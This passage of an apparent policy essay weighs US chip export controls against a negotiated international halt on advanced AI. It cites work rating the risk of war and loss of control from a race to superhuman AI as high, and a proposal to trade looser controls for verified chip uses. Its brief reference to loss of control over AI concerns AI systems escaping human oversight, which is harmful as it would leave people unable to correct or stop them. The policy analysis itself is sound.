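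However, governments may not use the time to negotiate. While controls work, the United States has less reason to limit itself, and China has a reason to wait for a stronger bargaining position. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a secure American lead might make an agreement unnecessary in the short term, since Washington could regulate the leading developers at home. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a US national project that could use such a lead to race to superhuman AI. They rate its risks of war and loss of control as high and prefer an agreed halt. Export controls would help with either the project or the halt.

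A trade might give both sides a reason to act early. Shavit suggests that the United States could relax its chip controls for uses that China agreed to have verified. This offer loses value as Huawei's processors improve and Chinese developers need Nvidia's less. Beijing kept most of the H200s that Washington licensed in 2026 from entering mainland China, so the offer may already be worth less than American negotiators would hope.
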